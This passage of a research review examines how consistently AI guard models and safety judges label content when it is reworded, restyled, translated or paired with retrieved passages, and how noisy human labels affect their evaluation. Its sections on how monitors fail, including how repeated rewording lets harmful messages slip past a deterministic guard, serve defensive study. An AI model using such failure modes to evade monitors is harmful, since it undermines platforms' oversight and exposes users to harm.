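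A likely reason is that the training drew each set of scores closer together but also made the guards stricter, which left more harmless responses near the threshold. That may still suit a company that worries more about missed harm than about blocked answers. The tradeoff matters little for ShieldGemma, because its 49% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than chance.

Pinneri and Louizos also rewrote responses in styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. All six guards flipped less often on confidently unsafe responses in these styles. But for confidently safe responses, the flip rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for its smaller version, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Granite Guardian 8B also did slightly worse on ambiguous responses. Some flips may be reasonable because the new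 styles change the tone a great deal, but few content policies would ban a harmless answer for being written in one of them.

A model's answers can also be consistent because they don't depend on the evidence. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. It classed an answer as dangerous if it stayed the same under paraphrasing but didn't rely on the image. The model with the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, also had the highest rate of dangerous answers, 98.5%. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two rates was −0.89. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, since an answer that flips can't count as dangerous. Likewise, a guard model that makes little use of the response it is judging will easily pass a paraphrase test.

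### Newer guards and reworded requests

Several newer guards hardly react to rewording, at least when only the user's request changes. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that check each action of an AI agent, such as sending an email, before the agent carries it out. The researchers kept 1,220 actions identical and reworded only the 58 user instructions behind them. Each instruction had six English variants: one with typing errors, one written by a person, and four from a language model (different vocabulary, terse, casual, and polite but wordy). A person read every variant. As a control, the researchers also sent the original instructions with a trivial change in spacing.

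The table shows the share of verdicts that changed for some of the guards:

| Guard | Spacing only | Six English rewordings | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.2–1.1% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 1.9–2.9% | 2.3–2.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | 5.7–6.4% | 6.2–6.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 12.4–14.9% | not tested |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 4.6–6.4% | 5.7–9.3% |
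| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 2.4–7.1% | 6.3–12.1% |

Nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's changes also occurred in the spacing control, which left the wording intact. Without that control, it would have looked like the guard most sensitive to wording. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model's rate of change exceeded its control rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, which its developers trained specifically to judge agents.

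Among the guards whose verdicts changed at all, most were affected more by translation than by paraphrasing. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was translated into Swahili. The people in the bilingual retest were no less consistent when a post was translated, but they could read both languages well and were judging the translated text itself.

The average across guard models can stay steady even when individual models react in opposite ways. When requests were polite and wordy, the share of harmless actions blocked fell by 4.8 percentage points for one small guard, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, and rose by 3.0 points for another, Qwen 3.5 9B.

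Gemini's perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles paraphrases. When the researchers removed the user's request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so it was deciding from the agent's record alone. The action under review was also the same in every version, which makes this test easier than the one by Pinneri and Louizos, who reworded the text that the guard had to judge.

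### When the judged text changes

Changing "you" to "they" affected how often Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged replies more than rewording in general did. Yue and Vance had another model paraphrase replies from deep in news discussions, using replies that few raters had found toxic. Haiku flagged 28.4% of the original replies, 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you", and 18.1% of the paraphrases that referred to the person as "they" instead. The similar rates for the originals and the paraphrases that kept "you" show only that this rewording had little net effect, because changes in opposite directions on individual replies may have cancelled out.

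Some sensitivity to "you" is reasonable, since insulting someone directly can do more harm than insulting a third party. But Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, and didn't flag the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as safety judges, which grade the answers of other models. Each judge graded ten versions each of 300 chatbot responses, on subjects such as financial advice and hiring decisions. GPT-4o mini gave two versions of the same response the same safety label 98.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-4o mini's Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.13, compared with 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

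These figures imply that GPT-4o mini gave more than 99% of all versions the same label, so its labels were almost certain to agree. Haiku changed its verdict more often, but its labels depended much more on which response it was reading. A company that chose its judge by percent agreement would pick GPT-4o mini, even though it barely distinguished between responses.

Of the ten versions, one was more enthusiastic than the original and another more hedged, and a cautious answer about money may really be safer than a confident one. The judges also ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so not every change was due to the wording.

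*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that changes in layout, such as extra blank lines, disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, four judges gave the expected label 72% of the time after paraphrasing and 50% to 62% after layout changes. But the pattern reversed on FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, where the figures were 58% after paraphrasing and 73% to 83% after layout changes. Each test used only about ten responses. The judges also gave the expected label only 68% of the time on unchanged HarmBench text, so many of the failures have nothing to do with rewording.

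### Encyclopedia passages next to the query

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing those documents changes a guard model's verdict. The study compared five guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful queries, each judged with and without five Wikipedia passages attached.

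The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on users' queries, ranging from 3% for the most consistent guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of each guard's changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged chatbots' answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

Unlike an earlier comment in a thread, a general encyclopedia passage is rarely relevant to whether a message is harmful. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though usually fewer, and a single passage had most of the effect that ten had.

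The direction of the changes suggests that the passages made the guards more lenient. On 1,569 harmless queries that sounded dangerous, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. In the threshold model, harmless text next to a query seems to raise the guard's threshold, which corrects false alarms on harmless queries but causes misses on harmful ones.

Two simple remedies helped only a little. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer cut the share of its verdicts that changed by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes in most cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes to query verdicts was for the worse.

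### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

A guard's verdict on a sentence can also depend on chance in its training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied this in older toxicity classifiers in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained one classifier 40 times and another 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point and other chance elements of training. They kept the versions whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the published classifier, 35 of the first and 18 of the second.

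At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34% of test sentences, and at least two of the 18 disagreed on 24%. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin, and argue that it violates people's right to fair procedure.

The comparison exaggerates the problem because the 34%, like a label flip rate, counts a sentence if even one version gives a different answer. Any two versions gave different answers on only 8.4% of sentences for one classifier and 6.9% for the other. On a typical disputed sentence, about 14% of versions gave one answer and 86% the other.

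The versions disagreed more on sentences that had divided human annotators, as one would expect if those sentences are borderline. But they also disagreed on some sentences that every annotator had labeled the same way, so those conflicts can't simply come from disagreement among the annotators.

A company that retrains a guard may therefore change about one verdict in twelve on contested material without making the guard any better or worse on average. Users whose posts are removed after such an update could reasonably complain of inconsistency, even if the guard never contradicts itself between updates. This also complicates tests of consistency training, because any further training will change some verdicts. Comparing each trained guard with one that had the same amount of training without the shared targets would separate the effect of the targets from the effect of further training.

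## Human labels as the yardstick for AI

Developers usually judge a guard model by how often its verdicts match human labels. If the annotators would change some of those labels when asked again, even a perfect model would score below 100%. Suppose annotators depart from their usual answers 15% of the time, as implied by the retests in which crowd workers repeated about 74% of their labels. A model that always gave the annotators' usual answers would match only 85% of the labels, and the rest would count as errors.

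Noisy labels also make it harder to tell good models apart. A model that gives the usual answer 95% of the time would score 81.5%, and one that does so 90% of the time would score 78%, so the 5-point gap between them shrinks to 3.5 points.

These calculations assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show how much the results depend on that assumption. If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 90% against them. But a model that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90% if it repeats every wrong label and errs on another 10% of the items. This could realistically happen in moderation, because a model trained on human labels also learns the mistakes that people share. A classifier that has learned to treat African American English as offensive will score well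 against labels with the same bias.

### Estimating an annotator's stable answer

Gordon and colleagues designed their "disagreement deconvolution" to keep people's slips from counting against a model. It scores the model against each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often, rather than a majority vote.

Their main example is the Jigsaw dataset, in which 4 to 10 people rated each of 1.8 million comments as toxic or not. It includes 100,696 repeat labels from people who had already rated the same comment. The researchers sorted comments into 20 bands by how the annotators had split, and measured how often people contradicted themselves in each band. Where about 60% of annotators had chosen one answer, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. By the formula for two readings, each label therefore had a 17.6% chance (p) of differing from the annotator's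 primary label.

The next step removes the expected slips from the observed split. With two possible answers, the correction is

stable share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

If 6 out of 10 annotators called a comment toxic, the stable share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The correction makes the majority larger because random slips pull every split towards 50–50. The method then draws ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and scores the model against all of them.

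The formula gives a negative share when a minority is smaller than p, and the method then sets that share to zero. If one annotator in ten calls a comment toxic and p is 12%, the estimated share of annotators who hold that view is zero. Some annotators in such minorities will have been careless, but others will have believed the label they gave.

### What fell from 0.95 to 0.73

Gordon and colleagues report their results as ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Their abstract says that the method corrects performance on toxic comments from 0.95 to 0.73, but those two numbers belong to different classifiers. The first is the ordinary score of the best published model. The second is the adjusted score of an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer:

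| Classifier | Scored against | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | Majority labels | 0.95 |
| Oracle | Majority labels | 1.00 |
| Oracle | Individual labels, uncorrected | 0.697 |
| Oracle | Stable answers, estimated from repeats | 0.734 |
| Oracle | Stable answers, estimated without repeats | 0.806 |
| A real model | Majority labels | 0.973 |
| The same model | Stable answers | 0.726 |

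Correcting for self-contradiction raises the oracle's score from 0.697 to 0.734. The large fall comes from disagreement between people. The oracle caught only 49% of the stable "toxic" answers, so about half of those answers came from people the majority had outvoted.

For datasets without repeat labels, the researchers predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and count the prediction errors as slips. This can count an unusual but consistent opinion as a slip. On a dataset of adult web pages, this method gave a slip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeat labels. On Jigsaw, switching to this method changed the oracle's score by 0.07, about twice the difference between correcting for slips and not correcting for them.

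Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments, because the oracle only labels them "toxic" or "not toxic". Suppose 80% of comments seem toxic to 2% of people, another 10% seem toxic to 40% of people, and the last 10% seem toxic to 80% of people. An oracle that gives the majority's answer would get a ROC AUC of 0.78 against individual opinions. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would get 0.91 against the same opinions.

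So the 0.73 partly reflects the loss of that ranking. The real model's ordinary score of 0.973 must have come from graded scores, because the model caught 82.7% of toxic comments, and yes-or-no verdicts with that catch rate could not score above 0.91. Gordon and colleagues do not say whether they also used graded scores to calculate its adjusted score of 0.726. If they did not, the drop from 0.973 to 0.726 overstates the effect of disagreement.

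The researchers also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking that person's most common answer as the truth. They estimated a slip rate of 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. The adjustment closed 27% of the gap between accuracy and its ideal value, and 36% of the gap for ROC AUC, so most of the error remained.

### One careful annotator and a supposed ceiling

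Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ToxiFrench*, found much steadier labels in their dataset of 53,622 comments from French online forums. The main annotator relabelled 500 of the comments, half toxic and half not, and agreed with the earlier labels 97–98% of the time, counting "maybe yes" as yes and "maybe no" as no. The annotator gave the same verdict without a "maybe" about 91% of the time.

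A second annotator agreed with the first on 97% of the toxic comments and 90% of the sample overall. Delaval and colleagues conclude from these two rates that no classifier could do much better than about 90% on this dataset. The best model in their benchmark reached 87%, which they see as consistent with that limit.

The self-agreement figure implies a much higher limit. An annotator who repeats 97.6% of their labels departs from their usual answer only about 1.2% of the time, so a model that had learned those usual answers could match nearly 99% of the annotator's labels.

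The 90% must come from the second annotator, and it measures how well one person predicted another's labels. If the second annotator agreed with the first on 97% of the toxic comments and 90% of a balanced sample, they agreed on only about 83% of the non-toxic ones. The second annotator apparently had a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic. A model can learn the first annotator's threshold from examples, and can therefore match the first annotator's labels better than the second annotator did.

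Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated annotators to test the claim in their title, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two annotators followed the same rule with a lot of random noise, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at 0.35. Because the two annotators were identical, they could equally represent one person labelling everything twice, so a person's agreement with themselves is not a ceiling either.

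A model can match people's labels more often than those people repeat their own, because random mistakes largely cancel out over many training labels and the model can learn the rule behind the labels. It then disagrees with a person's label only when that person makes a mistake. If people make random mistakes on 15% of items, the model can match 85% of their labels, while they repeat only 74.5% of their own.

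Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, made them less noisy, and hid some of the information they used from the model. The model still scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations. It scored lower mainly when it lacked information that mattered to the annotators or when its own answers were noisy. A guard model that cannot see the conversation may have the first problem. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that outperformed agreement between annotators.

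A rater's noise limits how well a model can score against that rater's labels, but not how good the model's judgments can be. Scoring the model against the combined answers from several readings would raise that limit if the readings tend toward the same answer.

### One truth or several

Correcting labels requires knowing why they vary. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation among four sources:

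- The item: a sarcastic comment may be hard for everybody to judge.
- The annotator: one person may be stricter than the others on every comment.
- The situation: someone may be tired or distracted on a particular day.
- The relations between annotators: some people may read comments in the same way as each other but differently from the rest.

In their framework, an item may have one correct label that every annotator is trying to find, or each annotator may have their own correct label, which they sometimes fail to express.

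To find out which description fits a task, Chew and colleagues look at how annotators review one another's work. Each annotator labels the items and explains the labels, and later all of them judge whether each label and explanation makes sense. If the rejected labels are mostly on the same few items, no matter who wrote or reviewed them, the task probably has one truth and some difficult items. If rejections depend mostly on who wrote the label and who reviewed it, the annotators probably have different truths.

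The researchers tried this on 500 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled them and reviewed the labels two months later. A statistical model divided the variation in their reviews as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the reviewer was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The pairing of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

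Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is better described as having several correct labels per item than one. But by their own criterion, the last two rows should then be much larger than the item's share, and together they are only about a quarter of it. The largest source is differences in the reviewers' strictness, which could mean that they applied one standard more or less leniently. In four of the 16 pairings, people reviewed their own labels. If people are kinder to their own work, that alone would make the pairing matter. The task looks like a mixture, with one correct label for some items and several for others, which Chew and colleagues expect of most tasks.

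Applying the framework to harm would require people to judge the same comments more than once. If only one annotator calls a comment hateful, and each person labels it once, nobody can tell whether that label reflects a lasting opinion or a momentary mistake. Chew and colleagues recommend collecting repeated judgments for this reason, and suggest that developers use the results to decide how to spend money. If there is one correct answer, clearer instructions and less ambiguous items will help most. If there are several, the developer should record who gave each label and keep the disagreement.

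### Replacing an annotator with a model

No individual annotator matches the majority perfectly, so a model doesn't need to match it perfectly to replace one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose the annotators are Ana, Ben and Chloe. For each comment, the test checks whether Ana or the model agrees better with Ben and Chloe. It calculates how often the model does at least as well as Ana and how often Ana does at least as well as the model. The model beats Ana if its rate is significantly higher than Ana's rate minus an allowance for the extra cost of human work. The test then repeats this for Ben and Chloe, correcting for multiple comparisons. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues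 tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

The test uses one label from each person and one answer from the model for each item, with no repeats or rewordings, so a model could pass and still reverse its answer when an item is reworded. People's inconsistency also makes the test easier to pass. If all the annotators share the same usual answers but depart from them 15% of the time, a model that is wrong about 15% of the comments will do as well as any of them.

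Those two error rates have different consequences. People make mistakes on different comments each time, so a second reviewer would catch many of them. A model with no randomness makes the same mistakes every time, so a user who finds a wording that gets past it can keep using that wording.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapt the test for datasets in which different people labelled different items. Their version repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panels falls by more than a set margin:

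margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people agree at an alpha of 0.8, the test allows agreement to fall by 0.02 when a model replaces one of them. If they agree at only 0.3, it allows a drop of 0.07. The larger allowance accounts for subjective tasks, but it also applies when the human labels are merely careless. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

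The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used the best of several prompting techniques, they passed in 95. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since each model had several chances, but whether a model qualified to replace a person often depended on the prompting technique. A team that runs such a test should therefore settle on a prompt beforehand, and give both the people and the model some items twice and some in reworded form.

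Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running it separately for each group.

### Error to remove or difference to keep

Researchers who treat variation as error argue that a moderation rule should give users the same verdict whichever moderator sees their post, and that a platform cannot both remove a post and leave it up. On this view, as Resnick and colleagues put it, a post either breaks the policy or does not, and disagreement shows only that the violation is hard to detect. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this approach where rules are detailed, because annotators with full guidelines agreed far more often than those without them.

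But high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators can agree because they all misread a concept or an instruction in the same way. From a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, they identify five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These need different remedies. Better training may prevent careless errors, for example, but it won't help someone judge a reply whose meaning depends on a comment they can't see.

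The opposing view is that disagreement is often information about the world. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call this approach "perspectivism" and argue against removing disagreement from the data. A majority vote can discard the judgments of the people who understand a comment best, such as members of a group that has reclaimed a slur. It also hides how divided people are. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 60% of people label each item positive, and a classifier labels every item positive. The classifier matches an individual person's label 60% of the time, but it matches the majority vote of a large panel almost 100% of the time.

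Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results, unless there is an objective truth and mistakes on obvious and borderline cases do equal harm. This method preserves differences of opinion, but it also counts all of the raters' accidental errors as opinions. Gordon and colleagues' oracle got its uncorrected score of 0.697 in essentially this way.

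Keeping individual judgments does not guarantee a range of views. Delaval and colleagues avoided majority votes so as not to lose minority perspectives, and relied on a few qualified annotators instead. They acknowledge that the resulting labels reflect a deliberate, non-neutral viewpoint. A model that matches these labels very well may still poorly predict what other French speakers find toxic.

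The two sides mostly disagree about differences between people, and neither has much reason to preserve a person's self-contradictions. Left in the data, these contradictions can look like a minority opinion that nobody holds. If everyone considers a comment toxic but mislabels it 15% of the time, 15% of the labels will be "not toxic."

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge an exception for people who are torn, since someone who keeps changing their answer might be content with either verdict. In that case, replacing the person's labels with a single stable answer would hide a useful sign that the comment is borderline.

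A platform that wants to enforce a written rule needs to train its model on the verdict that the rule requires. Random mistakes in the training labels do limited harm because the model averages over them, but it still learns any misreading that the labelers share. Money is therefore better spent on checking the guidelines than on collecting more labels from people who misread them in the same way. Test labels need more care because each mistake in them marks a correct answer from the model as wrong. The platform could collect several independent labels for each test item and have someone who knows the rule settle any disagreements.

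If the aim is to reflect people's opinions, the model should predict the share of people who would object to a comment, corrected for annotators' slips where repeat labels make that possible. The platform may also want separate shares for different groups. It still has to make one decision about each comment, and as Gordon and colleagues point out, even a model that predicted the shares perfectly would produce decisions that many people reject. But with these shares, the platform could choose openly how many objections, and from whom, are enough to remove a comment, instead of letting a majority vote among annotators decide that before training.

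## How much inconsistency can be accepted

A company that installs a guard model has to decide how many verdicts it will accept changing when messages are reworded. It could allow as many changes as its human moderators make, allow changes only on borderline messages, set a limit based on how serious the mistakes are, or require that equivalent messages always get the same verdict. The same model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

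### A million messages

Suppose a guard correctly classifies a million messages, 1,000 of which are harmful. It then classifies them again after each has been reworded without becoming more or less harmful. If it changes its verdict on 0.5% of the harmless messages and 50% of the harmful ones, it wrongly flags about 5,000 messages and misses 500. Pinneri and Louizos found rates in this range for several guards, although they counted a response as changed if any of several paraphrases changed its label.

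The guard has changed about 5,500 verdicts, or 0.55% of the total. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that half of the harmful messages now get through. The figure also gives the developer the wrong incentive, because halving the changes on harmless messages would remove 2,500 changes, while eliminating all changes on harmful messages would remove only 500.

The average of the two rates, about 25%, doesn't show that the guard now wrongly flags ten harmless messages for every harmful one it misses, or that only 9% of the messages it flags are harmful. A useful limit therefore needs separate numbers for harmful and harmless messages.

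### Matching the people it replaces

Human moderators have no single rate of inconsistency. In the retests, crowd workers contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the posts and trained annotators on 4% to 12%, though much of that difference may come from the material. A human rate is still an attractive limit for the guard because people already achieve it, and a guard that meets it is at least as consistent as the moderators it replaces. However, a limit of 25% would allow the guard to change 250,000 of the million verdicts, while people would probably change very few of theirs on such ordinary messages.

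Even with the right human figure for comparison, three differences between a guard and a person support a stricter limit for the guard. The first is that a machine's decisions are easier to make repeatable. A company can turn off a guard's sampling randomness for free and take a vote over several prompts with a few extra model calls, while having three moderators read every post triples the work. A formula always returns the same output for the same input, which Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) call the key advantage of algorithms in *Noise*, an article on inconsistent decisions in business. A reworded message is a different input, so this advantage doesn't guarantee that it will get the same verdict. Still, a limit based on human consistency would excuse some failures that the guard's owner could easily fix.

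Every copy of an AI monitor makes the same mistakes. Suppose a threatening phrase appears in 1,000 messages, and each message goes to a moderator who has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. About 100 messages get through. An AI monitor with the same average error rate might catch nine threatening phrases every time and always miss a tenth. If the tenth phrase becomes popular, all 1,000 messages containing it get through, on every platform that uses the same monitor. Moderators can share blind spots too, but they rarely all miss the same phrase.

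Finally, a sender can reword a blocked message and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 would get through is about 64%. Repeated attempts can also get past human moderators, but they work more slowly and may remember the sender, while an AI monitor judges each attempt separately unless its operator tracks repeated attempts. For harmful messages, the limit should therefore apply to the chance that any of several wordings gets through. For harmless messages, the chance that a single wording gets flagged matters more, because most people write them only once.

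Limiting a guard's inconsistency to the human level is still much better than setting no limit. To apply the limit, a company has to measure how often its moderators and its guard change their verdicts when content is reworded, which few companies seem to do. The limit works best as a minimum requirement, because it is hard to defend a guard that changes its verdicts on clear cases more often than people do.

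### Allowing changes only near the threshold

In the threshold model, noise often changes verdicts on messages near the threshold and rarely changes them on messages far from it, which suggests that the acceptable amount of inconsistency depends on the message. A company could accept frequent changes on borderline messages and almost none on blatant threats or polite questions about train times. If a guard's flip rate doesn't fall as messages get clearer, something other than ordinary noise is affecting its verdicts.

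This rule needs an independent way to decide which messages are borderline. If the company relies on the guard's own scores, the rule would allow every change by a guard that scores everything near 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos found that consistency training reduced the gap between the guards' confidence and their accuracy by up to 40%. That makes the scores a better guide, but a guard can still be wrong when its confidence is high. Using the verdicts of a separate group of people is safer. A message that nine or ten people out of ten call harmful is clear, and one that splits them six to four is borderline.

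Changes near the threshold also affect users, and may affect some groups more than others. If outsiders often find a community's slang borderline, its members will get inconsistent decisions more often than other users, even though the guard stays within its limit. The company would notice this only by comparing flip rates between groups.

### Putting a price on the mistakes

A limit can also be based on how much harm each mistake does. In the million messages, the 500 misses do more total harm than the 5,000 wrongful flags if one miss is more than about ten times as bad as one wrongful flag.

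How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on what the platform does with a flag. If a flag only sends the message to a moderator who spends half a minute on it, 5,000 flags take about 42 hours to review. If a flag deletes the message or suspends the account, the flags do much more harm. The harm from a miss also varies, since an insult that stays up for an hour is usually less serious than a credible threat.

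On its own, though, this approach limits errors rather than inconsistency. A monitor that always misses the same tenth of harmful messages lets through as much harm as one that misses a random tenth, if the messages are equally harmful and nobody tries again after being blocked. Inconsistency is useful evidence of error, but making the monitor more consistent reduces harm only if it also makes fewer mistakes.

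### Treating like cases alike

Many people would object to inconsistency even if it did no other harm. A user whose post was removed while another user's equivalent post stayed up has a reasonable complaint, however low the platform's error rate is. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, Kahneman argues that court judges should likewise be interchangeable and give the same sentence in the same case.

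Taken literally, the principle of treating like cases alike allows no changed verdicts at all, which is impossible if "like" means only "very similar". Suppose a writer turns a complaint about noisy neighbours into a death threat through 50 tiny edits. The platform should keep the first version and remove the last, so its verdict has to change somewhere in between, even though the versions on either side of that change are almost identical. A judge could avoid this only by giving every version the same verdict.

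Demanding full consistency makes more sense for versions that are equally harmful under the rule. Even then, people may fail to notice a small difference between two versions, and such differences can add up over a series of rewordings. A sensible limit on inconsistency for these pairs would be close to zero but not zero.

A platform can also judge similar cases consistently by getting them all wrong. Before Pinneri and Louizos trained it, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90, where anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so both sentences counted as unsafe. The second sentence is ordinary security advice, unless the conversation was about keeping out some group of people. If it was harmless, the training made the model's judgments consistent but wrong.

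Such a mistake is harder to find afterwards, because a test without human labels can show that something is wrong only while the guard gives the two versions different verdicts. A company should therefore measure a guard's accuracy on human-reviewed examples before and after training it to be consistent, and review the changed verdicts separately.

### What managers say they would accept

Businesses that depend on professional judgment face the same problem, and some have measured it with a noise audit, in which several professionals independently assess the same realistic cases. The organisation can then measure how much their answers differ without knowing the right answer.

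Kahneman and colleagues describe audits at two financial companies. About 70 employees took part at one and about 50 at the other. Each spent around half a day putting a dollar value on two to four cases that their own managers had helped to construct. The employees did not know that the exercise was about reliability. For each pair of employees, the researchers calculated

noise index = difference between the two values / average of the two values

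If one person says $600 and another $1,000, the index is $400 / $800, or 50%.

Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, which they considered acceptable for matters of judgment. The average difference was 48% at one company and 60% at the other. Employees with at least five years in the job differed about as much, by 46% and 62%. Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book on the subject, asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments. The median answer was 10%, but actual variation can be four to five times as high, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

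The executives' 10% figure can't serve as a limit for moderation. It refers to differences between dollar amounts, which aren't comparable to different verdicts on one post in ten. The audits also compared different people, so they don't show how often one person would change an answer. And the executives based the figure on intuition about what seemed reasonable, not on a calculation of what the inconsistency cost.

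Kahneman and colleagues asked executives at one organisation how much it would cost the company to assess a case at $115,000 or $85,000 when the best assessment was $100,000. Both errors were expensive, and over a year such errors added up to billions of dollars. Overpricing one customer doesn't make up for underpricing another, just as wrongly deleting one post doesn't make up for missing a threat. In the later interview, Sibony accepts that reducing noise may sometimes cost more than it is worth.

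A platform could follow the same procedure but set its own limits. Before a test, the people responsible for its rules would write down how many changed verdicts they would accept for each type of content, such as clear threats, borderline insults and harmless posts. Setting the limits in advance would make it harder to declare whatever the guard achieves good enough.

### Fixed scales for kappa

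Researchers often judge agreement by a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. According to *Benchmarks for kappa* on the CBU statistics Wiki, a kappa of 0.01 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Another common scale calls everything from about 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good", so the same result can sound quite different depending on the scale.

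Labels such as "substantial" agreement don't measure how much harm a disagreement causes. According to a handbook chapter from AgreeStat, standards of quality should vary from one field to another. "Substantial" agreement may be fine for sorting posts by topic but far too low for deciding whose account to close.

Kappa also depends on the share of messages that are harmful, so the same guard can meet a fixed cut-off on one collection of messages and miss it on another. In the million-message example, the kappa between the guard's verdicts on the original and reworded messages is 0.15, or "slight". If half of the messages were harmful and the guard changed its verdicts at the same two rates, kappa would be about 0.50, or "moderate". A company could therefore raise its guard's rating by two categories just by testing it on a collection with a larger share of harmful messages.

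### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms handle illegal content and enforce their own rules. It requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also give these figures for each official EU language.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use a common reporting template since July 2025. For each type of moderation system, they report accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violations that the system caught). They must describe how they calculated the figures, and may add how accurate their human reviewers are. The regulation sets no maximum error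 rate and does not require platforms to test whether a system gives the same verdict when a post is repeated or reworded.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warned that accuracy is misleading when harmful content is rare, and that the Act does not specify what counts as a correct decision. The guard in the million-message example classifies 99.45% of the reworded messages correctly, but a guard that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Precision and recall are more informative, but each platform still decides whose judgment to measure them against.

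Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures under the new template, for July to December 2025. The three measures together also reveal how common violations were in the data behind them:

prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of this table gives the result, allowing for rounding:

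| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% at most |
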